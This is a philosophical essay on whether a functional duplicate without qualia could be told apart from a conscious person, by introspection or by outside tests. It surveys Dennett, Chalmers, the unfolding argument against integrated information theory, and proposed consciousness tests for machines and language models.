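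He then imagines that surgeons cross Chase's taste nerves, so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase adapts completely. He calls sugar sweet again and passes every test he would have passed before the operation. Suppose physiologists discover that his brain managed this by adjusting the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. If this process comes before the quale, sugar gives Chase the old sweet quale again. If it comes after the quale, sugar still gives him a salty quale, but his memory of how sugar used to taste has changed to match. The physiologists can't tell from their findings whether the quale comes before or after this process, and neither can Chase.

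Dennett concludes that we don't apprehend qualia directly. Either we can't know whether they have changed, or we have to infer it from the kind of evidence that other people could also collect. He thinks nobody who believed in qualia meant properties like that. He also suspects that Chase went wrong when he separated the taste from his reaction to it. Chase's wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience, and the more Chase thinks about it, the more he agrees.

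All these cases involve a comparison with the past. A realist can therefore accept that we lack authority about whether a taste has changed and still hold that we have it about how something tastes now. Dennett, who has often met this reply, asks what the point is of claiming to know "how it is with me right now" if the knowledge doesn't help to decide between Chase's story and Sanborn's. But that knowledge might still include knowing that the coffee has some felt taste, which illusionists deny and which neither man's story gives him a reason to doubt.

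### Fading qualia

David Chalmers, a realist about qualia, describes people who would be wrong about their present qualia to argue that no such people could exist in our world. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he assumes for the sake of argument that a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, has no qualia. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip that does the same job replaces one of his neurons. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons are left. The functional organisation stays the same throughout.

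If Robot has no qualia, they must disappear somewhere along the series. If they disappear all at once, a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would make the difference between rich experience and none. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. The qualia would more plausibly fade, so he considers Joe, a system about halfway along. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble.

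Chalmers argues that Joe can't be like this, because Joe would be awake, rational and paying attention, yet wrong about everything he experiences. When our own experiences fade as we fall asleep, we also stop functioning as we do when wide awake. Some blind people insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experiences are as rich as his own. If so, nothing fades and Robot has qualia.

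The philosopher John Searle suggested a more frightening possibility, in which you notice that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could form the new thought, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and nobody would suggest that the chips are having the thought on their own. So if your qualia did fade in this way, you would go on judging that everything was normal, without any silent horror.

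### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's other argument is about duplicates with different qualia. Suppose his silicon duplicate has a blue experience where he has a red one. He divides the series between himself and the duplicate into ten equal steps. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so the experiences on either side of at least one step must differ noticeably.

Suppose you are the system on one side of that step. A surgeon copies the silicon circuit that makes the system on the other side different and installs it in your head next to the neurons that do the same job. A switch determines which of the two your brain uses. Each time the surgeon flips it, the apple you are looking at changes from red to blue or back in your experience. But your functional organisation is the same in both positions, so you don't notice anything and carry on with what you were doing.

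Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that if it could happen, it might be happening to all of us now, because the molecules in our brains change constantly while the functions stay the same. Someone could in principle try the experiment on him, but he sees no point, since he already knows he would report a constant red. He acknowledges that the argument has gaps. For example, it doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice or at the edge of attention. He thinks a theory that relied on these gaps would be arbitrary.

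He concludes that anything in our world with the same fine-grained functional organisation as you has the same qualia. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this claim is weaker than it may sound. It allows for functional duplicates with different qualia, or none, in worlds with other laws of nature. It could also be true even if no silicon system in our world were conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent silicon from having the right organisation.

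Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find the dancing qualia absurd. He thinks introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals before and after the switch. Chalmers can answer that he called such a mistake very unlikely, not contradictory. His reason is that rational people who pay attention generally judge their experiences correctly. But we have always learned about people's experiences only from their judgements and behaviour, so we can hardly use that record to show that the judgements are right. Anyone who doubts Robot's claim to see bright red will also want a reason to believe Joe, who makes the same claim.

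Illusionists agree with Chalmers that no qualia fade or dance in these cases, because they think you had none to lose when your neurons were replaced. Chalmers's argument covers only systems that share your organisation in detail. Even if he is right, a system that reached your judgements by a different route, as one without a middleman might, could lack qualia.

### Is an illusion of pain a pain?

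Many realists think the first-person test is mistaken from the start because it treats having a quale and seeming to have one as different things. Frankish quotes Searle's statement that, with consciousness, "the existence of the appearance *is* the reality". Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, quotes Galen Strawson making the same point about pain: "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". If a dentist told a patient that her toothache was only an illusion of pain, she would still want him to treat it. An illusion that hurts as much as a real toothache seems to be one. On this view, a system without qualia can't be under the illusion of having them, so you could never be in the position that the test is meant to rule out.

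Frankish replies that "seeming to have a greenish experience" can mean two things. One is having an introspective experience that itself feels greenish, in which case there is trivially no difference between seeming and reality. Illusionists mean the other, that introspection represents you as having an experience with a greenish feel, and you judge and react accordingly. The representation itself need not feel greenish. Realists will object that representing yourself as having a greenish experience is very different from having one. Frankish says this is what they disagree about.

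Other realists point out that you can retreat from "there is a green patch" to "there seems to be a green patch", but not to "there seems to seem to be one". Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting a sincere and attentive report of how things seem. Following Dennett, he suggests that our authority may be like a storyteller's. Nobody asks how Dostoevsky knew that Raskolnikov had light brown hair. The comparison is imperfect, since the dentist's patient can't choose a sensation the way Dostoevsky chose a hair colour. But it shows how someone could be impossible to correct without having observed anything.

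Pereboom, unlike Frankish, allows that the illusion itself seems to have a felt quality, and explains this as a further illusion. Frankish doesn't think this would lead to an endless series of illusions, because mental states seem to have felt qualities only when we introspect them, and our capacity to do so soon runs out. But he is puzzled about why a representation of an experience should seem to feel like the experience.

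An illusionist also has to account for how bad the toothache is. Frankish says the illusion can involve more than beliefs. It depends on sensory states that carry information about the pain's intensity and location, and these states set off thoughts, desires and emotions. People with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing, which suggests that at least some of what is bad about pain lies in our reactions to it. Frankish thinks that if we knew all the details, we couldn't clearly imagine a creature that had these states and reactions but no inner life like ours.

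Balog, in *Illusionism’s discontent*, objects to Frankish that if the right functions and representations guarantee an inner life, then zombies are inconceivable and the strongest reason for thinking that qualia resist physical explanation disappears. Physicalists could then simply believe in qualia. Frankish answers that he was predicting a change in our concepts. Our present idea of what an experience is like isn't functional, but we may replace it as we learn more about introspection, just as we see a magic trick differently once we know how it works.

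### Who is under the illusion?

An illusion also has to mislead somebody. If that somebody is an observer inside the brain, illusionists have brought back the Cartesian theatre that Dennett rejected. Frankish says that no inner observer is needed. Once the brain has produced an introspective representation, many simple subsystems each handle part of the reaction to it, and none of them is an observer. If anything is under the illusion, it is the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system.

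Split-brain patients complicate this answer. Surgeons have cut the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of their brains, and each half then behaves in some ways like a separate mind, although the patients still feel like one person. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga point out that if consciousness is an introspective illusion, both halves must be able to introspect and be misled. They review the experiments and tentatively conclude that both can. They also suggest that an intact brain may contain many local illusions. If so, when you look inward and answer "yes", that answer may not come from a single observer making a single check.

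### Acquaintance

Chalmers thinks you have better evidence for your qualia than your judgements about them. According to Frankish, he holds that you are directly acquainted with any felt quality you have. The duplicate has no qualia to be acquainted with, so it lacks this evidence, even though its judgements play the same role as yours. The earlier calculation left this evidence out.

Frankish argues that to think or speak about a quale, you have to represent it, and a representation can be false. So the certainty that acquaintance provides could never carry over to your thoughts, let alone to what you tell other people. Acquaintance also seems to require a subject that exists before any representation does, and Frankish doesn't see how a physical organism could be one. Philip Goff objects that a datum needn't be certain. Frankish accepts this, but says that realists who allow the datum to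 be questioned have agreed to debate on the illusionist's terms.

Balog offers a physicalist account of acquaintance. When you attend to a pain and think about it, she says, the pain is part of the thought and helps to make the thought about pain. Most thoughts about pain contain no pain, such as the thought you express when you tell your dentist that you are not in pain. But when the experience is part of the thought, you don't need anything separate from the experience to know that it is there. Balog thinks this also explains why brain science seems to leave something out, since you can learn all about a neural state without being in it.

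If Balog is right, a duplicate without qualia can't have the thought you have when you attend to the stripe. It can have a thought with the same causes and effects, and express it in the same words, but without the felt redness it isn't the same thought. This is probably the best reply to the claim that the duplicate makes the same judgement as you.

Frankish doubts that putting a quale into a thought would make the thought about it, just as putting iron filings into a representation wouldn't make it represent iron. Balog says only that the included experience *partly* determines what the thought is about, and Frankish complains that she doesn't explain what else determines this. She asks where illusionists think our idea of felt redness comes from. We can assemble the idea of a unicorn from ideas of real things, but the idea of felt redness seems too simple to be assembled this way. She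 says it would be a miracle if we could think so directly about qualities that nothing has.

Frankish suspects the idea only appears simple. We may combine a general idea of an inner quality with an ability to recognise one of our sensory states, as a believer at a séance might think about "that kind of ectoplasm". He admits this is only the beginning of an explanation.

If Chalmers or Balog is right, you would know that you had qualia, and your duplicate, who is just as sure, would be mistaken. Similarly, a person who is wide awake can know that she is awake, even though a dreamer may be equally convinced. But acquaintance would still not provide a test of which of you had qualia, because you and your duplicate would get the same results from any check you could think of.

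### Why we can't imagine the illusion

Illusionists admit that the illusion of qualia would be a peculiar one. If two lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, you can easily understand that they might be equal, even while they still look unequal. François Kammerer, whose work Frankish discusses, observes that we have trouble even making sense of the idea that qualia are an illusion, let alone believing it. For example, if you try to imagine that your toothache only seems to hurt, you will probably imagine a toothache that hurts.

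Kammerer thinks we introspect with the help of an innate theory about minds. The theory treats an experience of a tomato as misleading if it affects you exactly as seeing a real tomato does but there is no tomato there. This works well for tomatoes, but it leads to a contradiction if we apply it to pain:

1. A misleading experience of pain affects you exactly as a correct one does.
2. When you correctly experience pain, you are in pain.
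3. So anything that affects you in exactly that way includes your being in pain.
4. But the experience is misleading only if you are not in pain.

If our minds use this theory, we can't conceive of an illusion of pain, even if one is possible. To state their view without contradiction, illusionists have to mean something more technical by "illusion", such as a false representation that the mind reliably produces and that persists even when we know it's false.

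Frankish finds the proposal promising but doesn't claim it shows that illusionism is true. A realist could agree that we have this innate theory and add that it is correct. But if Kammerer is right, our failure to imagine the illusion is poor evidence against illusionism, since we would fail whether or not it was true.

### Shabasson's four pictures

Shabasson argues that realism is incoherent, however realists relate an experience to our knowledge of it. By an experience he means a state that it is like something to be in, and he distinguishes this from a person's awareness of the state. He thinks a realist has only four options:

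- We have experiences, and our awareness of them could be mistaken.
- We have only the awareness.
- We have only the experiences.
- We have experiences, and our awareness of them is infallible.

To show what is wrong with the idea of mistaken awareness, Shabasson imagines a chamber that you enter for ten minutes. One setting puts you in agony that you are aware of as intense pleasure, and the other gives you intense pleasure that you are aware of as agony. He bets that you would choose the first. You would be glad of your choice while inside and remember the time fondly afterwards. What it is like for you would then depend entirely on your awareness, and the underlying experience would contribute nothing.

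A realist can resist this by distinguishing small mistakes from total ones. People may briefly mistake a sensation of cold for one of heat, but it doesn't follow that anyone could mistake agony for pleasure for ten minutes. Shabasson counts awareness as fallible if any error is possible, but his chamber requires an enormous error.

Shabasson argues that if there is only awareness, it has nothing to be aware of. He says it couldn't be aware of itself, because knowing something is always different from the thing known, just as knowing that snow is white is different from snow's being white. But snow is not a state of mind, and the thought "I am now thinking" is an example of the thing it is about. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin similarly holds that having an experiential property and being aware of having it are the same thing. Shabasson needs a better argument than the snow example to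 rule this out, although Nida-Rümelin still has to explain how having a feeling could be the same as being aware of it.

He argues against experiences without awareness by comparing two anaesthetics. The old one prevents pain, while the new one lets the pain occur but stops you from becoming aware of it. He says you couldn't tell the difference, so you couldn't care which one you received. Many realists would agree that experience requires awareness. But a realist who separates experience from access, as Block does, might refuse the new anaesthetic before the operation, arguing that failing to notice a pain doesn't stop it from hurting.

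Most of the realists would choose infallible awareness, but Shabasson objects that this would make any definition of an experience circular. If you always know when you are having an experience, he argues, this knowledge is one of the experience's essential properties, so the definition has to mention it. An experience is then a state that has certain other properties and that its owner knows to be an experience. Taking an example from J. A. Burgess, he compares this to defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. To find out whether Prince Charles knows that an animal is a cow, we would first have to find out whether it is one.

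Shabasson says that if the other properties were enough for an experience, someone could have the experience without knowing it. This doesn't follow, because the other properties could guarantee the knowledge. Similarly, we can define an equilateral triangle by its three equal sides and leave out its angles, but the angles must still be equal.

Shabasson claims only that illusionism is probably true, because he can't exclude the possibility that qualia exist in a way humans can't understand. His argument does show that realists still have to identify the properties that would make an experience and the knowledge of it inseparable. He quotes Joseph Levine, who finds it impossible either to separate the reddishness of an experience from the awareness of it or to explain coherently how the two could be inseparable.

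## Could an outside observer tell by any test?

You can't test for your own qualia by introspection, because a functional duplicate without qualia would reach the same conclusion about itself. An outside observer starts with less evidence than you have, because at first she has only what you say and do. But she can also examine your brain and compare you with other people and with machines.

### Why behaviour cannot decide

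Suppose the observer shows you the flag and records everything that follows. You match the afterimage to a red paint sample, say that you see a stripe, and add that no words could convey its redness. Call the whole record D. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that you have qualia and 0.1 to the hypothesis that you are a functional duplicate without them. If you have qualia, she thinks you would behave like this with a probability of 0.95, since people sometimes blink or misunderstand an instruction. A duplicate blinks and misunderstands just as often, so its probability of producing D is also 0.95. After seeing D, her probability that you have qualia is

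0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.9.

How much D should change the observer's credence that you have qualia depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of D if you have qualia divided by its probability if you don't. Here the ratio is 1, as it was for your own introspective check, so her credence stays the same. Another observer who started at 0.2 would stay at 0.2, and no amount of evidence about your behaviour would bring their credences closer together.

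Behaviour is still good evidence on other questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the observer hears answers through a wall. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to the speaker being a person with qualia, 0.1 to it being a functional duplicate without them, and 0.3 to it being a recording of fixed answers, which would be right with a probability of only 0.01. After she hears the right answers, the three probabilities are about 0.853, 0.142 and 0.004. Qualia have become more probable because the recording is now very improbable, but the person is still exactly six times as probable as the duplicate. Tests for consciousness often look persuasive because they rule out something like the recording.

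### Reports as data

Dennett designed a method for studying consciousness within this limit. In *Consciousness Explained* he calls it heterophenomenology, meaning the description of someone else's experience. An experimenter records what a subject says, interprets the sounds as sincere statements, and compiles them into an account of how things seem to the subject. The subject has final authority over this account, but the experimenter reads it much like a novel, taking no position on whether the things in it exist. Your account of the flag would include a red stripe with an indescribable redness. The experimenter would then have to explain why you are convinced of both, and the explanation might or might not mention a quale.

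Joseph Levine has objected that a theory must explain our experiences themselves, not only our judgements about them. If he is right, heterophenomenology leaves out what made consciousness puzzling. Dennett replies that any experiences you don't believe you have are as hidden from you as they are from the experimenter, and that if you believe you have experiences that you don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) similarly objects that Block can keep experience separate from access only by supposing that there are "experiences that you don't know you're having".

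The dilemma omits the case that matters most to realists, in which you have a felt quality and correctly believe that you have it. The experimenter records the belief and stays neutral about the quality. A realist can accept this as a way of collecting data, as long as nobody assumes that a theory only has to explain the belief. But it can't help the observer tell you from your duplicate, because you would both describe the flag in the same words.

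### Brain markers and reports

An observer can take the case off a drone and see whether it has a screen inside. Inspecting a system for qualia is harder because the observer first has to know which physical feature to look for. Researchers usually try to find a marker, a measurable feature of the brain that is present when people report experiences and absent when they don't. They can then look for it in people who can't report anything.

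In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe a successful marker called the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. In awake people, the response spreads across the cortex and varies from one electrode to another. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. The index measures this variety, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries.

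The index gets its authority from reports. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues point out in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that experiments on consciousness measure what people report, or something researchers already know to go with reports. If a silent patient has a high index, a doctor can infer that he is probably in the kind of state in which other people say they are conscious. To infer that he has qualia, she has to assume that people who report qualia have them, which is what the observer wanted to test. If everyone reported qualia but nobody had them, researchers would have obtained the same readings, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

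A realist can try to escape from this circle by starting with himself. If he knows by acquaintance that he has qualia, he can measure his own brain and look for the same features in others. But his brain combines living cells, circuits with loops, and a certain functional organisation, and he can't tell from one brain which of these his qualia depend on. To find out, he would have to examine systems that have some of these features without the others, and then decide whether to believe their reports.

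### The unfolding argument

Integrated information theory (IIT) is another attempt to identify the right feature. According to Barrett and colleagues, its proponents start with six properties they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and derive from them what a conscious physical system must be like. Roughly, the present state of the whole system must carry information about its own past and future states that its parts don't carry separately. One of the theory's measures of this integrated information is called φ.

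In a feedforward network, where signals travel only from input towards output, φ is always zero. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's activity can later affect that same unit. The cortex has many such loops. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme also considers them essential to consciousness in his recurrent processing theory.

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment can support a theory of this kind, because for any recurrent network there is an "unfolded" feedforward network that does the same job. A button that turns a lamp on and off is a simple example. The recurrent version needs one unit, which stores whether the lamp is on and feeds this back to itself at the next step. If the lamp is off and you press, wait and press again, it turns on, stays on and turns off. The feedforward version has three units in a row, one for each step. Each unit combines the previous state with whether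 the button is pressed at that step, and passes the result on. The two versions agree on all eight possible sequences of three steps. A fourth step would need a fourth unit, so the feedforward version matches the recurrent one only for as many steps as it has units.

The full argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which rest on people's reports.
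2. For every recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some brain measurement is a sign of consciousness, because they are trying to find out how consciousness depends on the brain.

Supporters of IIT must then either accept that unfolded systems can be conscious, which makes their theory false, or deny it, in which case no experiment can show that they are right.

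Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons who replace the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant, which has no feedback loops. The implant receives and sends the same trains of spikes as the old tissue, so the rest of her brain works as before. The patient still says that she enjoys the sound of light rain. If loops are essential to conscious hearing, her experience has changed, but nothing she says or does will reveal the change.

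An engineer could also add φ to a feedforward network without changing its behaviour, by inserting a device with a high φ followed by a part that undoes whatever the device did. An accurate camera does the same when it turns the picture on a screen back into the signal that produced it. With a suitable device, the system would report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

Defenders of IIT had already accepted that systems can behave alike but differ in φ. *Consciousness* (2014) describes a "perfect" zombie, a feedforward system that copies human behaviour for a limited time. Unlike Chalmers's zombie, it is physically different from you, and mathematicians can say in principle how to construct it. If IIT is true, it is exactly the kind of system the middleman argument requires, one with your judgements and reports but none of your qualia. Feedforward copies generally need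 many more units than the original, but *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes copies with the same number of states, which need no extra memory. Moon and Pae (2018) add in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* that if integrated information makes so little difference to what a system does, the use of consciousness becomes mysterious.

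An observer who looks inside a network can at least find out which kind it is. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain. At a chosen delay, the two had the same statistical relation between input and output, but φ was 0.28 bits in the first and zero in the second. The paper proves that no number of trials limited to inputs and outputs could establish that the first network was integrated. Recording from one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording from all four did so after about four. These odds concern only φ, and the study leaves open whether φ has anything to do with experience.

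### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of the unfolding argument can say that the fourth premise is too strict, because a brain measurement may come to count as evidence. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* recommends testing the theory on human brains and then using it to draw conclusions about other systems. It concludes that ordinary computers can't support consciousness, however much their behaviour resembles ours.

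In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) also want to test theories on humans first, using brain measurements and first-person evidence as well as behaviour. They argue that the unfolding argument would rule out functionalist theories too. Their example is Blockhead, Block's imaginary robot, which holds conversations by looking up replies in an enormous table. It behaves like an intelligent person, but functionalists can deny that it is intelligent because it doesn't process information in the right way. Behaviour doesn't reveal this difference in processing, just as it doesn't reveal whether a system has loops.

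Doerig and colleagues tried to exempt functionalist theories from the difficulty that theories about loops face. Global workspace theory, for example, is a functionalist theory on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, such as memory and planning. Doerig and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can broadcast too, if each layer copies the information to the next and other processes can read it from any layer. This is true, but a lookup table could give the same answers without broadcasting anything. So Usher and colleagues seem right that theories about internal functions face the same difficulty.

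Human experiments can also count against theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, discuss a study of 256 people in which supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance what would count against each. IIT's supporters expected sustained synchronised activity towards the back of the brain, and global workspace supporters expected a burst of activity at the front when a stimulus disappeared, but the researchers found neither.

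Nobody has yet tested φ itself in a brain. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has calculated IIT's quantities for any real physical system, and those quantities aren't well defined for a brain because calculating them requires the next state to depend only on the present one. Under the usual ways of describing a brain, its next state also depends on earlier ones. The perturbational complexity index is only a proxy for integrated information, and its results arguably fit global workspace theory as well.

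Even if φ matched every human report perfectly, we couldn't use that match to decide whether an unfolded duplicate was conscious. The duplicate would report being conscious even though its φ implied that it wasn't. Human data would give us no basis for trusting one over the other, because the two would never have disagreed in humans.

Some defenders of IIT appeal to first-person experience instead. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT separates experience so completely from anything measurable that we couldn't trust reports about it. Yet the properties from which IIT starts are based on such reports. A defender could say that he knows these properties by acquaintance, but he couldn't show this to anyone who doubted it.

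### False or trivial

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, accepts that the problem extends to functionalist theories and draws a more drastic conclusion. On his account, an experimenter tests a theory by comparing its prediction, based on a system's inner workings, with an inference from the system's reports and behaviour. If the system is replaced with one that behaves identically but works differently, the inference stays the same. If the prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as false. If the prediction never changes, whatever the replacement, it depends on behaviour alone, so it can never disagree with the inference and the theory is trivial.

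Hoel's example of a trivial theory is Dennett's claim that the global availability of information in the brain is consciousness, rather than a cause of it. Dennett compares consciousness to fame. Suppose an earthquake keeps a promising novelist off the cover of *Time* and out of the news just before he would have become famous. He was never famous, even briefly, because fame consists of later effects that never happened. Hoel objects that if consciousness is just the availability of information for report and behaviour, reports and behaviour can never contradict the theory.

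This seems too quick. A brain scan might show that information was widely available to memory and planning in a person who sincerely denied being aware of it, and Dennett would then have to explain the mismatch. The other half of the dilemma is also open to question. Hoel calls a theory false when its prediction about a duplicate conflicts with the duplicate's reports, but a realist may reply that we shouldn't trust those reports.

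Hoel thinks a theory can avoid both problems by tying consciousness to continual learning. He cites work by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, who found that a static feedforward network can't serve as a universal replacement for a recurrent network whose connections change as it runs. This result excludes one kind of duplicate, but the middleman argument doesn't require a duplicate to be static, and a system without qualia might also learn.

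### Tests for machines

Yampolskiy (2017), in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, proposes testing machines with visual illusions. The machine looks at an illusion it hasn't met before and answers a multiple-choice question, such as how many black dots it sees. If it keeps giving the answers that people give, he concludes that it has experienced the illusions. A machine guessing among four options would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving ten human answers in a row.

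This rules out luck, but not a machine that processes the pictures as we do and feels nothing. Yampolskiy considers the objection that a machine might use a model of the human mind to predict what people would see. He replies that if the model generates experiences, the whole system has them. But the test was supposed to find out whether it does. According to a review he quotes, quite simple models are subject to some human illusions, including models that only imitate the filtering done by cells in the visual system. He takes such results to show that even simple AI systems have rudimentary consciousness, but a realist could equally take them to show that the test is easy to pass.

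An illusionist shouldn't be much more impressed. A machine that judges two equal lines to be unequal misrepresents the lines, but it would have to misrepresent its own states to be under the illusion of qualia.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test that comes closer to this. As Yampolskiy describes it, the testers look for signs that a machine understands from experience how it feels to be conscious, such as talk of a soul or an afterlife. They have to keep the machine from learning what people have said on these subjects, or it could repeat what it had learned. The test resembles Brownstein's island of zombies who have never met anyone with qualia. If the machine came up with the idea of an indescribable inner redness by itself, something in its workings must have prompted it. An illusionist would take this as good evidence that the machine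 had the illusion, and would think there was nothing further to find. A realist who thinks that only qualia could prompt such talk would take it as evidence of qualia, but one who accepts that a zombie would say the same things would learn much less from it.

Schneider also suggested a chip test, in which surgeons replace part of a person's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience has gone missing. If the person notices a loss, the chip has failed to do everything the old tissue did. If the chip does exactly the same job, she will report no change, like the patient with the hearing implant. To an illusionist, her report of no change would show that the chip had preserved everything there was to preserve. A realist would need a further argument to conclude that her experience was intact, such as Chalmers's case against fading qualia.

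Language models can't take Schneider and Turner's test in its original form because, as He and colleagues note, a system trained on human text reproduces the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. Since 2025, researchers have therefore tried to check such models' reports against their internal states. In one kind of experiment, they add a pattern that stands for some concept to the model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to Hoel, the best evidence for introspection in these models is that they occasionally detect such a pattern, but a shallow mechanism might explain this. Better results would show that a model's internal states can cause its reports about them. A realist could still ask whether those states feel like anything. An illusionist would be less interested in accuracy than in a consistent mistake, in which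 the model's self-monitoring, rather than its training text, led it to attribute felt qualities to states that have none.

Hoel argues that we can already rule out consciousness in current language models. They don't go on learning after release, so a lookup table could in principle replace one of them. He says that no testable and non-trivial theory could count the table as conscious, and that the models are too close to such tables for any such theory to count them as conscious either. But a system that no testable theory counts as conscious might still have qualia that no test could reveal.

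In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for combining many kinds of evidence instead of relying on a single test. They set aside the question of what consciousness is and ask which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. The features belong to five levels: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organisation of a whole organism, and the relations between an organism and its environment. You decide how likely each level is to be the one that matters, then assess how well the system does at each. The framework gives plausible results for a human and a thermostat. For current language models, results range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how people read the evidence and which levels they favour. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating these figures as an established range for the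 probability of consciousness.

A simplified example with two levels shows why the results vary so much. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a machine has what consciousness requires if consciousness depends on computation, but only 5 per cent sure if it depends on causal structure. If you give computation a weight of 0.8 and causal structure a weight of 0.2, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If you swap the weights, it falls to 0.22, although you have learned nothing more about the machine.

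We can't use behaviour to choose the weights, because duplicates that differ at the deeper levels behave the same. The framework also assumes that experience depends on organisation at some level, so two systems with the same organisation at every level will always get the same score. A realist who accepts this assumption and has some independent reason for the weights can read a high score as the probability that a machine has qualia. An illusionist would take a high score to mean that the machine probably resembles us in the ways we associate with consciousness. Whether the machine also had the illusion of qualia would depend on how it represented its own states.

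## If no test can tell the two apart, does any difference remain?

Neither introspection nor an outside test can distinguish you from a functional duplicate without qualia. This alone doesn't show that there is no difference. The drone with a screen inside gives the same verdicts as the drone without one, but they are still different machines. People who conclude that there is nothing to distinguish, because having a quale is the same as seeming to have one, therefore need a further premise.

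### Is an undetectable difference meaningless?

One such premise comes from the logical positivists, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that a statement about the world means something only if some possible observation would count for or against it. If this view, called verificationism, is correct, and you and your duplicate pass all the same tests, then it is meaningless to say that you have a quale and your duplicate doesn't.

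Few philosophers accept verificationism now. One common objection is that no observation counts for or against verificationism itself. Another is that the view seems to rule out ordinary facts. For example, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, although nobody will ever find out which. A verificationist can reply that somebody could have counted them at the time.

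In a more disturbing example, a patient wakes up during an operation, but one drug keeps her from moving and another makes her forget everything. The next day, neither she nor the surgeon can tell whether she was in pain, yet it obviously matters. But her pain would have affected what she thought at the time and how badly she wanted the operation to stop. You and your duplicate never differ even in this way. The example therefore refutes the idea that every fact leaves a trace, but not the idea that every fact could in principle make a difference to some observer.

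Whether any test can tell the two apart depends on whose observations count. A realist who thinks we are directly acquainted with our qualia will say that you can verify that you have one, even if nobody else can. To reject this, the verificationist must insist that a check counts only if your duplicate would get a different result, and the realist has no reason to agree.

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett defends a narrower principle that he calls first-person operationalism, which rules out being conscious of something without believing that you are. Because it applies only to consciousness, it doesn't affect the case of Caesar's hair. It has some appeal, since a pain that you never believed you had would be strange. But it makes belief *necessary* for consciousness, and to remove the difference between you and your duplicate, belief would have to be *sufficient*. Both of you believe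 that you have qualia, so the principle is consistent with only one of you being right.

### Should we posit something that explains nothing?

Illusionists don't need a theory of meaning, because they can grant that it makes sense to say you have a quale and argue that we have no reason to believe it. Dennett compares qualia that have no effects to massless gremlins in a car's cylinders that don't make the engine run any faster or slower. We understand the claim that the gremlins exist, but we reject it because we can explain everything the engine does without them.

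Frankish uses this kind of reasoning against Russellian monism, a theory on which physics describes only what matter does, and qualia are part of what matter is in itself. Philip Goff, who defends a version of the theory, points out that it is consistent with everything science has found. Frankish replies that this is because the theory makes no predictions about how any physical system will behave. He calls the added qualia a "fifth wheel" whose only use is to support our conviction that we have direct access to them.

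Parsimony supports a weaker conclusion than verificationism does. It gives us a reason not to believe in an undetectable difference, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Realists also deny that it applies here. They think qualia are part of the evidence, not something we posit to explain it, so a theory that leaves them out fails to explain something it should.

The two sides can agree on some of the evidence. Schwitzgebel suggests listing clear examples of states that are conscious and states that aren't, and defining consciousness as the most obvious thing that the first group has and the second lacks. Frankish accepts this definition and agrees that there is such a thing. He thinks it is whatever disposes us to judge that the states in the first group have felt qualities, while a realist thinks it is the felt qualities themselves.

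We also don't know how many people would describe the evidence as realists do. *No Problem* (2019) uses a cross-cultural study to argue that the concept of phenomenal consciousness isn't widespread. This would be surprising if everyone's experience made the phenomenon obvious. But Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, suggests that people may have concepts of particular states, such as feeling pain, without one concept that covers them all. A child can notice that a toothache hurts without any general idea of felt qualities, so the study is at most weak evidence against the realist.

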